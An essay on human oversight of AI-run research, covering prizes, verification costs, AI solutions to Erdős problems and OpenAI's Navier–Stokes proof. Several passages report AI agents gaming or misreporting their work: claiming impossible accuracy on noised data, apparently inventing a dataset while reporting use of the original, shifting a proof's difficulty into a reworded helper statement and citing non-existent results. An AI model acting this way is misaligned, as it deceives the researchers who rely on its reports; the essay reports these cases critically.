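# Human oversight of AI-run research: which breakthroughs merit reward and which questions need human framing

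## The decisions in a research project, and what it means to oversee them

AI-run research is research in which AI agents do most of the work between the question and the written result, with little human input. An agent is an AI model that acts in many steps and uses tools such as literature search, computer code or laboratory robots. These agents now generate hypotheses, analyse data, prove theorems and write papers. People still mostly decide what to study, what would count as an answer, which results deserve a follow-up and who gets funding or prizes. Overseeing AI-run research means making those decisions, or at least keeping the power to change them.

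An agent works in a loop, whereas a chatbot gives one reply and stops. Once someone gives it a goal, the agent breaks the goal into smaller tasks, picks a tool for the first, reads the result, looks for mistakes and adjusts its plan before the next step. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes this cycle and adds that many systems divide it among specialised components. A simple example is "Albert", which two researchers at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built to study simulated worlds with invented laws of nature. ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) lists Albert's parts: an Explorer makes the first observations, a Theorist proposes hypotheses, a Technician operates the simulated instruments, a Chronicler condenses the memory and a Director manages the whole.

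Some systems also run physical experiments. King's group built an early one in the 2000s, a robot named Adam that studied yeast genes. Adam formed hypotheses, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and revised its hypotheses based on the results. But it could choose only among growth experiments of a kind people had defined beforehand, so its autonomy depended on a good deal of human framing.

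### Seven decisions in one invented project

A research project has seven points at which a person or a machine can make the decision. Suppose a port authority keeps losing steel bolts to rust and hires a team that uses a research agent.

1. Area. The port could pay for research on coatings, on alloys or on better inspection. Its managers pick coatings. An agent could have ranked the options, but only after someone had told it how the port weighs cost against safety.
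2. Question. The managers ask for a zinc-free coating that protects bolts from sea spray for ten years. They rule out zinc because they worry about the harbour's shellfish.
3. Success criterion. Nobody wants to wait ten years, so the engineers settle on a stand-in: after 1,000 hours in a salt-spray chamber, rust may cover no more than 1% of the bolt.
4. Method and execution. The agent reads the literature, proposes 400 recipes, sends 60 to a robotic laboratory and varies the best ones. People approve anything hazardous and refill the bottles.
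5. Verification. Three coatings pass. A second laboratory mixes them from the written recipes and repeats the test. Somebody has to decide how much of this checking to pay for.
6. Selection of results. The agent has also produced eleven side findings and a draft paper on each. The port can afford a trial on the pier for one coating, and its engineers have time to read perhaps two of the papers.
7. Reward. The port pays the sum it promised. Other teams notice what earned the money and plan accordingly.

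A person could step in at any of these points, and it is often hard to tell afterwards whether anyone did. King therefore wants a record of who selected the problem, supplied the key hypothesis, designed the experiment and interpreted the result. He would weigh each human contribution by its importance, so that replacing a reagent bottle does not count as much as supplying the decisive idea. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, add that no outsider can observe whether a researcher "chose" a hypothesis that an AI had ranked first. They ask for a named person who answers for the question, can give reasons for it and has real authority to reject the AI's proposal. This requirement is easier to check, and an engineer who clicks "approve" on sixty recipes in an hour would not meet it.

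### Bounties and recognition prizes

The port's payment is a bounty, which is money promised in advance to whoever solves a stated problem. Economists call this an inducement prize. A recognition prize, such as a Nobel Prize, is awarded afterwards for work that a committee judges important. The two kinds of prize require human judgement at different times. Whoever posts a bounty must settle the area, the question and the success criterion before anyone starts, while a prize committee can leave all of that to the researchers and judge the results.

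A bounty is meant to draw effort to one target, including effort from people the sponsor has never heard of. Windham recounts in *A Taxonomy of Technology Prizes and Contests* how the British Parliament offered £20,000 in 1714 for a practical way to find longitude at sea. The clockmaker John Harrison solved the problem with an accurate marine chronometer. Although the question was clear, the board in charge never gave him the prize money. Historians attribute this to the astronomers who had come to dominate the board and who favoured a rival method.

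Recognition prizes can honour a discovery that nobody would have thought to request. They can also build public support for research and attract young people to it. In *Innovation inducement prizes*, a review of the economics, Williams reports wide agreement that bounties, by contrast, seldom suit basic research, because sponsors cannot specify the desired result in advance.

Mathematics is a partial exception. The Wolfskehl Prize, created in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, had a criterion that left little room for dispute, and Andrew Wiles collected it in 1997. By contrast, Williams describes a $30 million prize that a group of US electric utilities offered in 1992 for an energy-efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool won on the technical specifications, but the utilities had tied most of the money to sales of at least 250,000 units by 1997. Too few people bought the refrigerator, many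 say because of its price, and Whirlpool never received the prize. If the specifications had been the only criterion, the utilities would have paid in full for a refrigerator that too few customers wanted.

The overall effect of bounties is less certain than their long history suggests. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found little quantitative evidence on whether prizes spur innovation, partly because it is hard to tell what would have happened without them.

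### Why a proof takes seconds to check and an experiment takes months

A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A program checks the steps mechanically, without materials or any judgment of the author, so it can check many proofs in seconds, though very large ones take longer.

According to Heidari and Mohseni, formal verification shows only that the formalised statement follows, given the formalisation and a trustworthy checker. Somebody still has to confirm that the statement expresses the question people meant to ask. A successful check also does not explain the result. Heidari and Mohseni separate "verified" findings from "understood" ones, which members of the research community can explain, defend and contest. Physics already has examples of findings that can be checked but not yet explained. Krenn and Champion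 (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, report that an AI system designed more than a dozen gravitational wave detectors that are, in theory, more sensitive than existing designs. The researchers could compute that the designs worked, but after half a year of analysis they still could not say why.

To check a laboratory claim, someone has to repeat the experiment, because a program cannot verify the claim step by step. That means ordering materials, waiting for cells to grow and working out what the first team actually did. Even ordinary instructions can be ambiguous in ways that affect the result. King quotes a yeast protocol that says to incubate "with shaking overnight at 30 °C", and asks whether that means 12 hours or 24, and 20 revolutions a minute or 400.

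The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology shows how much work it can take to check published results. The project set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers and completed 50, from 23 papers (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021, *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*). The data needed to calculate the size of the original effects were publicly accessible for only 4 of the 193. The journal eLife published the project's first articles in 2014 and its last in 2021, according to its editors Rodgers and Collings (2021) in *What have we learned?* The project was unusually careful, with every protocol peer reviewed before work began, so the seven years don't indicate how long a single replication takes, but none of this checking could be done in seconds.

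Robots can speed this up somewhat. King describes how Eve, Adam's successor, helped test published claims about breast cancer cells. The tests found significant evidence that 43 claims were repeatable, and evidence that 22 also held up under changed conditions, such as a different team or cell line. But King warns that a robot can repeat a systematic error with great precision.

### What goes wrong without oversight

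Agents can produce candidate results much faster than laboratories and reviewers can test them. The most obvious danger is that weak results use up the capacity for testing. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) argues that no community of human reviewers could evaluate ten times the present volume of journal papers. In experimental fields, weak results also waste instrument time and replication capacity.

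Bad results can also look complete. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes tests that Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues ran on two research agents, one of them a version of Sakana AI's The AI Scientist. That agent sometimes reported 95 or even 100% accuracy on data to which the researchers had added so much noise that such scores were impossible. Both agents seemed at times to invent a dataset and then report that they had used the original. Shah proposes that journals audit the logs and code as well as the paper.

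A result can be genuine and meet the success criterion as written, but not serve the criterion's purpose. The port's coating might survive 1,000 hours of salt spray and then flake off in the first frost, which the test didn't include. Something similar actually happened with the refrigerator.

A skewed choice of problems is harder to spot because each result may be sound. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that automated selection may favour problems that are cheap to study, easy to measure or likely to give a positive result over slow, uncertain or socially important work.

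### "Cannot yet" and "should not"

People might keep a decision because current systems make it badly ("cannot yet"), or because it depends on what people value and so ought to be theirs however good the systems become ("should not"). Only the first reason stops applying when the systems improve.

There is some evidence that AI cannot yet frame research problems. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that AlphaFold, the system that predicts protein structures, solved a problem that people had formally stated fifty years earlier, with an unambiguous test. Its success is therefore little evidence of whether AI can find such problems. Research taste, the ability to tell in advance which questions will prove important and workable, is also hard to define. Krenn and Champion describe a project in which more than a hundred research group leaders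 rated over 4,000 AI-generated ideas, but the researchers still could not explain what makes an idea interesting. This is weaker evidence of AI's limits than it seems, because a model might learn to predict the ratings even if no one can explain them.

King also counts choosing important questions among human strengths, but says this is true for now and may change. The survey cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Where the AI was already stronger, adding a person often lowered performance. So anyone who reserves a decision for people because AI cannot yet make it should keep testing whether that is still true.

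The argument that AI should not choose research questions starts from the observation that a question matters only if it matters to someone. *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* (Tan, 2025) notes that a tree does not prioritise climate research. What people study, and what they regard as a breakthrough, reflects human values, priorities and needs. Money, attention and laboratory time are limited, so pursuing one question means neglecting others, and nobody can hold an AI to account for that choice.

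Even if importance depends on human priorities, a system that knew those priorities well enough could apply them for us. Heidari and Mohseni give the strongest answer to this objection. They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, and they grant that it might predict perfectly what people want. But they argue that an election would still be necessary even if an AI could forecast it with certainty, because the result has authority from citizens having deliberated and voted. Research priorities likewise get their authority from deliberation among the people they affect, who partly work out what they value by deliberating.

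Critics can object that scientists and funders already choose most questions with little input from the public. Heidari and Mohseni agree, and see this as a reason to include more people in the deliberation. A harder objection is that slower, human-led science could lead to more deaths. They respond that people could use a treatment that works before anyone understands it, and that in an emergency AI could also do the investigating and interpreting while people keep control of the direction. They concede that some harm would remain.

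The election comparison seems most convincing for choosing the research area and for rewards paid with public money. It is much less convincing for running and checking experiments, and Heidari and Mohseni themselves would leave many routine choices to machines. The success criterion falls in between because it combines a technical question (whether 1,000 hours of salt spray is a fair substitute for ten years at sea) with a non-technical one (whether to protect the shellfish).

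### The aim of fully autonomous science

Others want machines to choose the questions too. Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist and the chief executive of Sony AI, proposed the Nobel Turing Challenge in 2016. Its goal is to develop AI systems that can autonomously make major discoveries and win a Nobel Prize by 2050 (Kitano, 2021, *Nobel Turing Challenge*). The prize symbolizes the quality of the work. The systems would also have to choose research topics strategically and explain why their discoveries matter.

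Kitano argues against having humans select which scientific questions to pursue. Scientists pursue what looks significant today, but he argues that a great discovery may depend on earlier findings that looked worthless, and that a search guided by expected value will stop before it reaches them. He would have machines generate and test as many hypotheses as possible without ranking them by importance. His model is the board game Go, where a program that began with random moves came to outperform one that had learned from human games.

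Kitano also explains where the comparison with Go is weak. Go has exact rules and a finite number of positions, while the space of scientific hypotheses is open-ended and testing one usually takes an experiment. The need for experiments gives human priorities a role again. Kitano expects large experiments to be expensive and investors to want a return, so the choice of problems will reflect what investors value. The owner's intentions would influence even a system left to explore freely.

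King, who helps organise the challenge, thinks progress is ahead of schedule. To qualify, a system must contribute the decisive idea itself, produce a result that passes independent verification, and succeed on more than one problem.

ARIA is funding an early trial of the same ambition. Its call for AI Scientists, systems meant to carry out the whole research process, drew 245 applications. ARIA's *AI in Science* reports that the agency doubled the call's budget to £6 million for 12 nine-month projects. The topics include Alzheimer's drugs, battery lifetimes and display materials. Each team takes on one problem its system should solve and another it will probably struggle with.

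ARIA's *AI Scientist* calls for the full sequence from hypothesis to written report, but it lets applicants name the research area and problem because current systems are specialised. Each final report must state clearly what any human did along the way.

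## The Erdős problems: a priced list of questions meets cheap AI proofs

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions, mostly in number theory and combinatorics, and promised money for the answers to many of them. He chose the questions and left others to find the methods. Since late 2025, AI systems have answered a good number of these questions, including a few that specialists had worked on for decades.

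### What Erdős paid for, and who pays now

Ronald Graham, a friend of Erdős who later looked after the prize fund, recalled in Nautilus' *Cash for Math* (2017) that Erdős would describe a problem he could not solve and guess what it was worth. The sums ranged from $25 into the thousands, depending on how hard Erdős expected the problem to be. In 1974 he paid his first major sum, $1,000, to Endre Szemerédi for solving one of these problems. Szemerédi later won the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, for work that stemmed mainly from that solution.

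Erdős sometimes raised the prize for a problem that remained unsolved. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*, he offered $300 in 1982 for settling his unit distance conjecture and raised this to $500 around 1995. His offers were not always consistent. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who now catalogues the problems, lists the highest recorded offer where several exist. He considers the prize a reasonable measure of how interesting or difficult Erdős thought a problem was.

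Someone had to judge whether a partial answer deserved a prize. The Erdős Problems website records that Erdős gave the mathematician Kahn a $100 "consolation prize" for proving an approximate version of a conjecture. Graham was stricter. When a new result came very close to settling a $500 problem, he admired it but paid nothing, because he could not see where he would draw the line next time.

The Combinatorics Foundation now honours the prizes. Its *Erdős Problems* page requires that Erdős documented the offer in a publication of his own and that the solution has appeared in a reputable peer-reviewed journal. Even then, the foundation may pay all, part or none of the sum. Neither its page nor the press coverage of the main AI solutions mentions a payment for one. The journal requirement may partly explain this, since most of the solutions are only months old. It is also unclear who would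 collect the money, because the unit distance paper lists its author as "OpenAI" and the foundation's page has no rule for AI-made proofs.

### What "open" means in Bloom's database

Bloom began collecting the problems in early 2023 for his own use. Erdős had scattered them over more than 1,500 papers and many letters, and had stated some of them ambiguously, so Bloom often had to work out the most sensible version. By 17 October 2026 the database held 1,221 problems, of which 645 were open, according to Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era*.

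Bloom warns visitors not to assume that a problem marked "unsolved" really is unsolved. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that in practice the label means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find it. Published solutions can be hard to find. The two found one for a listed problem in a paper titled "On a problem of P. Erdős".

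Many early AI successes therefore came from searching the literature. OpenAI faced a backlash in October 2025 after some of its researchers presented such finds as mathematical breakthroughs by GPT-5, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. That Christmas two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced what they believed was the first fully autonomous AI solution to an Erdős problem, number 333. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that within hours another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the question in a 1977 paper.

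In January 2026 the pair solved Problem 728, for which nobody could find an earlier solution. But the website's statement of the problem was vague. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the AI's first proof settled one reading, and that it was unclear whether Erdős had meant that one. People had to decide what would count as an answer after the AI had produced its first proof.

Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, started a public wiki that records AI contributions to the Erdős problems. The number of entries is not a reliable measure of progress because, as Tao has warned, evidence of this kind mostly does not come from controlled conditions. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, summarises a 2026 lecture in which he observed that people announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the cost and how much a mathematician steered the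 model. It can also be hard to tell how much of the answer was already in the literature.

In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind ran Gemini on 700 problems labelled "open" and reported 13 successes, of which four were new solutions and nine were old ones that people had forgotten. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) rejects 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the count mixes proving with searching and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open. Checking was also laborious. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that the team graded 200 candidate solutions and found only 6.5% "meaningfully correct".

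### AlphaProof Nexus and "a few hundred dollars per problem"

Formal proofs avoid most of that grading. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues used them to test another Google DeepMind system, AlphaProof Nexus, on many open problems (*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, 2026).

The user gives the system a Lean file that states a theorem, with the placeholder "sorry" where the proof should go. A language model drafts a proof, Lean tries to compile it and returns any errors, and the model revises the draft. If the proof still has gaps when a session ends, the model records its findings for the next session.

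The full version of the system can also pass individual gaps to AlphaProof, an older DeepMind system trained to prove olympiad-level theorems in Lean, and it keeps a shared pool of unfinished proofs. Lean can only accept or reject a proof, so it cannot rank unfinished attempts by how promising they are. A cheaper language model therefore compares them for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system turns the results into chess-style ratings and uses these to decide which attempts to develop further. Finally, a validator checks that the proof compiles and that the agent has not tampered with the theorem.

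The team ran this version of the agent on all 353 Erdős statements then available in Lean, stopping each search after 3,000 sessions if it had found nothing. The agent proved nine. Mathematicians on the team then checked that each Lean statement matched the original question. In Problem 125, for example, the word "density" was ambiguous. The agent proved the statement under one meaning, people corrected it to use another, and the agent proved the corrected statement too.

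The figure "nine of 353" also counts statements rather than problems. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the nine statements belong to seven problems, and that the system unambiguously resolved only four of those problems. For Problem 138, it proved a variant, but the main question stayed open.

The same system proved 44 (9%) of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Gemini had translated these conjectures into Lean, so to catch mistranslations the team made the agent first prove that each formal definition produced the right opening terms of the sequence. Three months later, *OEIS Open* (2026) reported that general-purpose models had resolved between 22% and 30% of the same 492 conjectures with a budget of $50 each. Adamczewski and Bloom call the mathematical significance of these conjectures uncertain, so the rise is better evidence of what models can prove than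 of the value of the results.

The failures show why the Lean check mattered. In many failed attempts, the agent moved the entire difficulty into one helper statement that slightly reworded the target, and telling it not to did not help. In others, it relied on "established results" from the literature that did not exist. A referee might miss either problem in a long written proof, but in Lean both leave a visible gap.

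Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost of the Erdős solutions at a few hundred dollars per problem, but this covers only the computing for successful searches. It leaves out the 344 statements on which the system failed. They acknowledge that finding the tractable problems was a significant expense in itself, but do not give the total. If each failure had cost $300, the failures would have added more than $11,000 to the cost of each of the nine proofs. The real figure could well be higher, because failed searches ran to the session limit while successful ones stopped early. *h1* (2026), which compares a newer prover with AlphaProof Nexus on six of the problems, also reports costs only for successful searches and acknowledges this limit.

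### The unit distance counterexample

None of these results had settled a problem at the centre of a field. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had done so by disproving the unit distance conjecture.

In 1946 Erdős studied how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. He found a rescaled grid that does a little better, and conjectured that the number of pairs could grow only barely faster than *n*. The model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero, for infinitely many values of *n*. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014, which means roughly 1% more pairs per point every time the number of points doubles. The conjecture had ruled out even a small gain that keeps compounding in this way.

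Erdős's grid rests on the Gaussian integers, the numbers *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. To improve on the grid, the model kept the scale fixed and moved to a richer number system at each step. It showed that suitable systems exist by using deep results from algebraic number theory that few people had thought relevant to points on a plane. The more obvious approach is to pick one richer number system and use larger and larger pieces of it, but Sawin explained that this only gives Erdős's old bound again, as The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports.

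Noga Alon of Princeton believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, and Bloom had put it on a list of his ten favourite Erdős problems only a month before, so neglect cannot explain this success. Nine mathematicians checked the proof, and *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version with their comments. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote there that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation. Bloom gave a "moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem. He and three others soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

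The wider problem remains open because there is still a large gap between the new construction and the best upper bound, which dates from 1984. OpenAI found the proof while testing the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but its announcement does not give the size of that collection, so readers who could judge the proof still could not tell how often such a model fails.

### FrontierMath Erdős: 68 problems chosen in advance

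Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built a benchmark to record the missing failures. Bloom chose the problems, and Epoch AI published *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* on 1 September 2026.

Bloom had criticised the use of his website as a benchmark because its problems differ so much in difficulty and importance. Many of those that AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. So he picked 68 of the 652 problems that were open in August 2026, aiming for the most interesting and apparently difficult ones. Any solution had to merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it, and interest many people in the field. He estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before.

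He admits that the choice of problems is personal. Seven of the 68 concern one of his favourite topics, Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum. When a problem could be read in several ways, he chose the reading that best captured its spirit, usually the hardest. Volunteers and DeepMind staff had already written 50 of the statements in Lean. Epoch AI used software to translate the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each translation.

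Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access, but it could search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. To succeed, it had to prove the statement or its negation in Lean. A separate program then checked that the proof addressed exactly the stated conjecture and added no assumptions.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI metered it at an older model's rates, which turned out to be about half the real ones. Astra's budget was therefore larger than the rules allowed. It disproved a third conjecture in that run for $405, but Epoch AI did not count it.

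Epoch AI then let Astra try again, with bigger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts it solved five problems.

| Problem | Question | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How small can the largest of *n* whole numbers be if all their subsets have different sums? | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a graph that is very nearly two-colourable still need infinitely many colours? | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
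| 126 | How few primes can divide the pairwise sums of *n* numbers? | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | How many edges force a graph to contain every tree of a given size? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Does every fractional growth rate in a certain range occur for some forbidden graph? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it perhaps his first serious problem. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) have the required property that every subset has a different sum. The largest of the first *n* powers of two is half of 2^*n*. Earlier work had reduced the largest number needed to about 22% of 2^*n*, and Erdős believed that it could not fall below some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Astra showed that it can fall below any fixed fraction if *n* is large enough.

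By 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the list's 68 problems. Many of those solutions came in OpenAI's release of more than 700 AI-written papers that month. The papers covered at least 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems that the company had given its agents. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not disclose which problems the agents had failed to solve.

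### From $47 to $44,000

Successful runs in the table cost between $47 and $1,384. The average across the five problems, counting only the cheapest success for each, is about $317, close to the "few hundred dollars" that Tsoukalas and colleagues reported.

Epoch AI also reported that all the attempts together cost over $220,000. That is more than $44,000 for each of the five solved problems, about 140 times the average cost of a successful run. The 14 successful runs in the table cost less than $4,600 in total, or around 2% of the money. Most of the rest was spent on problems that Astra never solved, including 172 completed attempts on 56 of them.

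Neither figure is wrong, but they measure different costs. Another proof of Problem 74, which is already known to be within reach, should cost between $47 and $271. Starting with 68 open problems and no idea which can be solved means paying for the failures too. Under the benchmark's own rules, about $20,000 of attempts produced two solutions, or roughly $10,000 each. Later attempts were less productive because they retried problems that earlier attempts had failed to solve. The $44,000 figure is specific to one model, one list and a rather unsystematic set of retries, so it should not be treated as a standard price for a theorem.

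The same caution applies to OpenAI's statement in August 2026 that each of ten new mathematical results had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that the company had not said how many problems it had spent similar sums on without success.

All these figures cover only computing, not the time Bloom spent choosing the problems or the time mathematicians will need to understand the proofs.

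### Do Erdős's prices still guide anyone?

The prize Erdős offered for a problem reflected both how hard he expected it to be and how much he cared about the answer. For human mathematicians, these usually went together. A problem that good mathematicians failed to solve for decades gathered partial results and a reputation, and newcomers could see from a higher prize that it was worth taking seriously.

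The prices are much less useful for predicting what machines will find difficult. Bloom listed what a person would have needed to find the unit distance counterexample: plenty of time, a willingness to try to prove Erdős wrong, the idea of moving his construction into other number systems, and command of a specialised theory. Few people met all four conditions, but a model that had broad knowledge and could work at length did. Similarly, Price solved Problem 1196 with a single prompt, without knowing its history. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Tao said that everyone who had worked on the problem made the same slightly wrong first move. The proof of Problem 548, which had been open since 1962, turned out to be a short counting argument.

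Machines also have difficulties that people don't. The unit distance proof takes 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, but a later formal version ran to 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the written proof could cite. A model that had the right idea for such a problem might still fail a $300 test that demands a formal proof, because its score depends partly on which theorems volunteers have already added to the library.

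Still, the two kinds of difficulty are somewhat related. Astra solved Problems 74 and 126 cheaply and in every attempt, using elementary arguments. Problem 571, whose proof Bloom considers the hardest of the five, cost $617, and Astra solved it in one of three attempts. Five problems are too few to establish a pattern, and nobody could have looked up these costs beforehand.

The prizes don't work as a financial incentive for AI users either. Anyone who paid the benchmark's average of $10,000 per solution to win a typical Erdős prize of a few hundred dollars would lose most of that money. In the past, the prizes rarely covered a mathematician's time, and the honour counted for more. AI companies instead want to show what their models can do. The problems they work on now depend largely on Bloom's list and on which problems someone has written in Lean.

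AI has removed some experts' incentive to work on the problems. Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying because he sees no point once AI can do it. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and is one of the most active contributors to Bloom's website, carries on and enjoys taking apart, simplifying and generalising the models' arguments.

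The prices are more reliable as a record of what Erdős thought important, but Bloom did not rely on them even for that. The 68 problems Bloom chose include many with large prizes and many with none, and he left out some with large prizes. He had to judge afresh which answers mathematicians would still want if a machine could supply them.

Adamczewski and Bloom add that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that finding them is the harder part of much of mathematics. They also expect the effect of the five solutions to depend on whether people understand the ideas in them. Bloom has started on this himself by recasting the disproof of Problem 1 in terms of lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which he found more natural. Working out how the proof of Problem 571 relates to the large body of earlier work on that problem will take longer,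 and the Erdős prizes don't reward that work.

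## The Navier–Stokes proof and who can be rewarded for it

The Millennium Prizes are worth $1 million each, while most Erdős prizes are worth a few hundred dollars. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, created the Millennium Prizes in 2000 for solutions to seven famous unsolved problems. Before 2026 mathematicians had settled only one, the Poincaré conjecture, and Grigori Perelman, who proved it, turned the money down. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved another, the Navier–Stokes problem, but the company didn't want the money either.

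### How OpenAI came to work on the problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years nobody knew whether the equations allowed a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed within a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity or "blowup". A real fluid cannot reach infinite speed, so the equations would stop describing real fluids at a blowup.

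OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company had been training a new internal model since 28 August and that the model was doing unusually well in mathematics. It adds that on 1 September staff heard a rumour that someone had resolved two Millennium problems, so they set the model to work on all six open ones, along with a few other important problems and some "easier" ones. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

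People kept making decisions after the agents had started. They gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to separate groups, so that some agents tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth while others tried to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a version of one of the easier problems, which concerned the Euler equations. These equations leave out viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flow. OpenAI's researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution to build on. They also replaced the model with a further trained version partway through, and used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and share them.

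The group that found the proof had received hints of this kind. It had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

An Estonian radio commentary, ERR's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, describes the mathematicians as coordinators who did not shape the content. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. The second description seems fairer, because dropping the other problems and choosing which partial results to spread are decisions about method, even if the agents wrote every line of the argument.

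OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI's published token counts allow a rough check. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens (fragments of words) the agents wrote for all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. About 130 billion of them went into Navier–Stokes, or $6.5 million at the same price. The internal model may cost more or less to run, but the prize would almost certainly not have covered it. Unlike most cost figures for the Erdős problems, the $15 million includes the problems on which the agents failed.

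### Which question the proof answered

For a fluid of constant density, the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, ν its viscosity and *f* an outside force, such as stirring. The Euler equations are the same with ν = 0.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of the Navier–Stokes problem contains four statements, and proving any one of them solves the problem. In statements A and B, the fluid's motion always stays smooth when no outside force acts. A covers unlimited space, and B covers space that repeats periodically. OpenAI's agents proved statements C and D, in which the motion can break down in those two settings when a smooth outside force is allowed.

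Allowing a force helps a great deal because a mathematician can pick a flow first, then use the equation to calculate the force that would produce it. This would be easy if the force could also become infinite, so the hard part is finding a flow that blows up while the force stays smooth. The agents' flow is a vortex that starts from rest, spirals inward and stretches like spaghetti. The terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity become enormous near the centre, but they cancel so precisely that only a smooth force remains. Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, first developed this approach, known as forcing, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

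Since A allows no force and C does, C is not the opposite of A. A proof of C leaves open whether a fluid that nobody stirs stays smooth, which many experts had understood to be the problem. Scientific American called the problem solved as written, but expected some mathematicians to say that the solution used a loophole. "Loophole" is a little harsh, since the institute had put the force in the official text. Still, meeting the written criterion was easier than answering the question many people cared about.

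The gap closed after ten weeks, on 20 November, when Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematics professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published an AI-assisted proof that solutions to the equations can blow up with no outside force.

### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent nearly a year on related problems, with help from Codex and Anthropic's Claude, and by early September they had found a blowup in the Euler equations with an outside force. OpenAI says it later realised that the rumour of 1 September was about them. The rumour was wrong, because they had not solved a Millennium problem at that point.

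On the evening before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster published a statement saying that OpenAI had begun its effort only after receiving information about the pair's work. He had asked whether the model had access to their Codex sessions, which contained drafts, or had trained on them. By his account, OpenAI assured him that the model had not consulted users' data but did not answer when he pressed it about training. He said he was not making an accusation.

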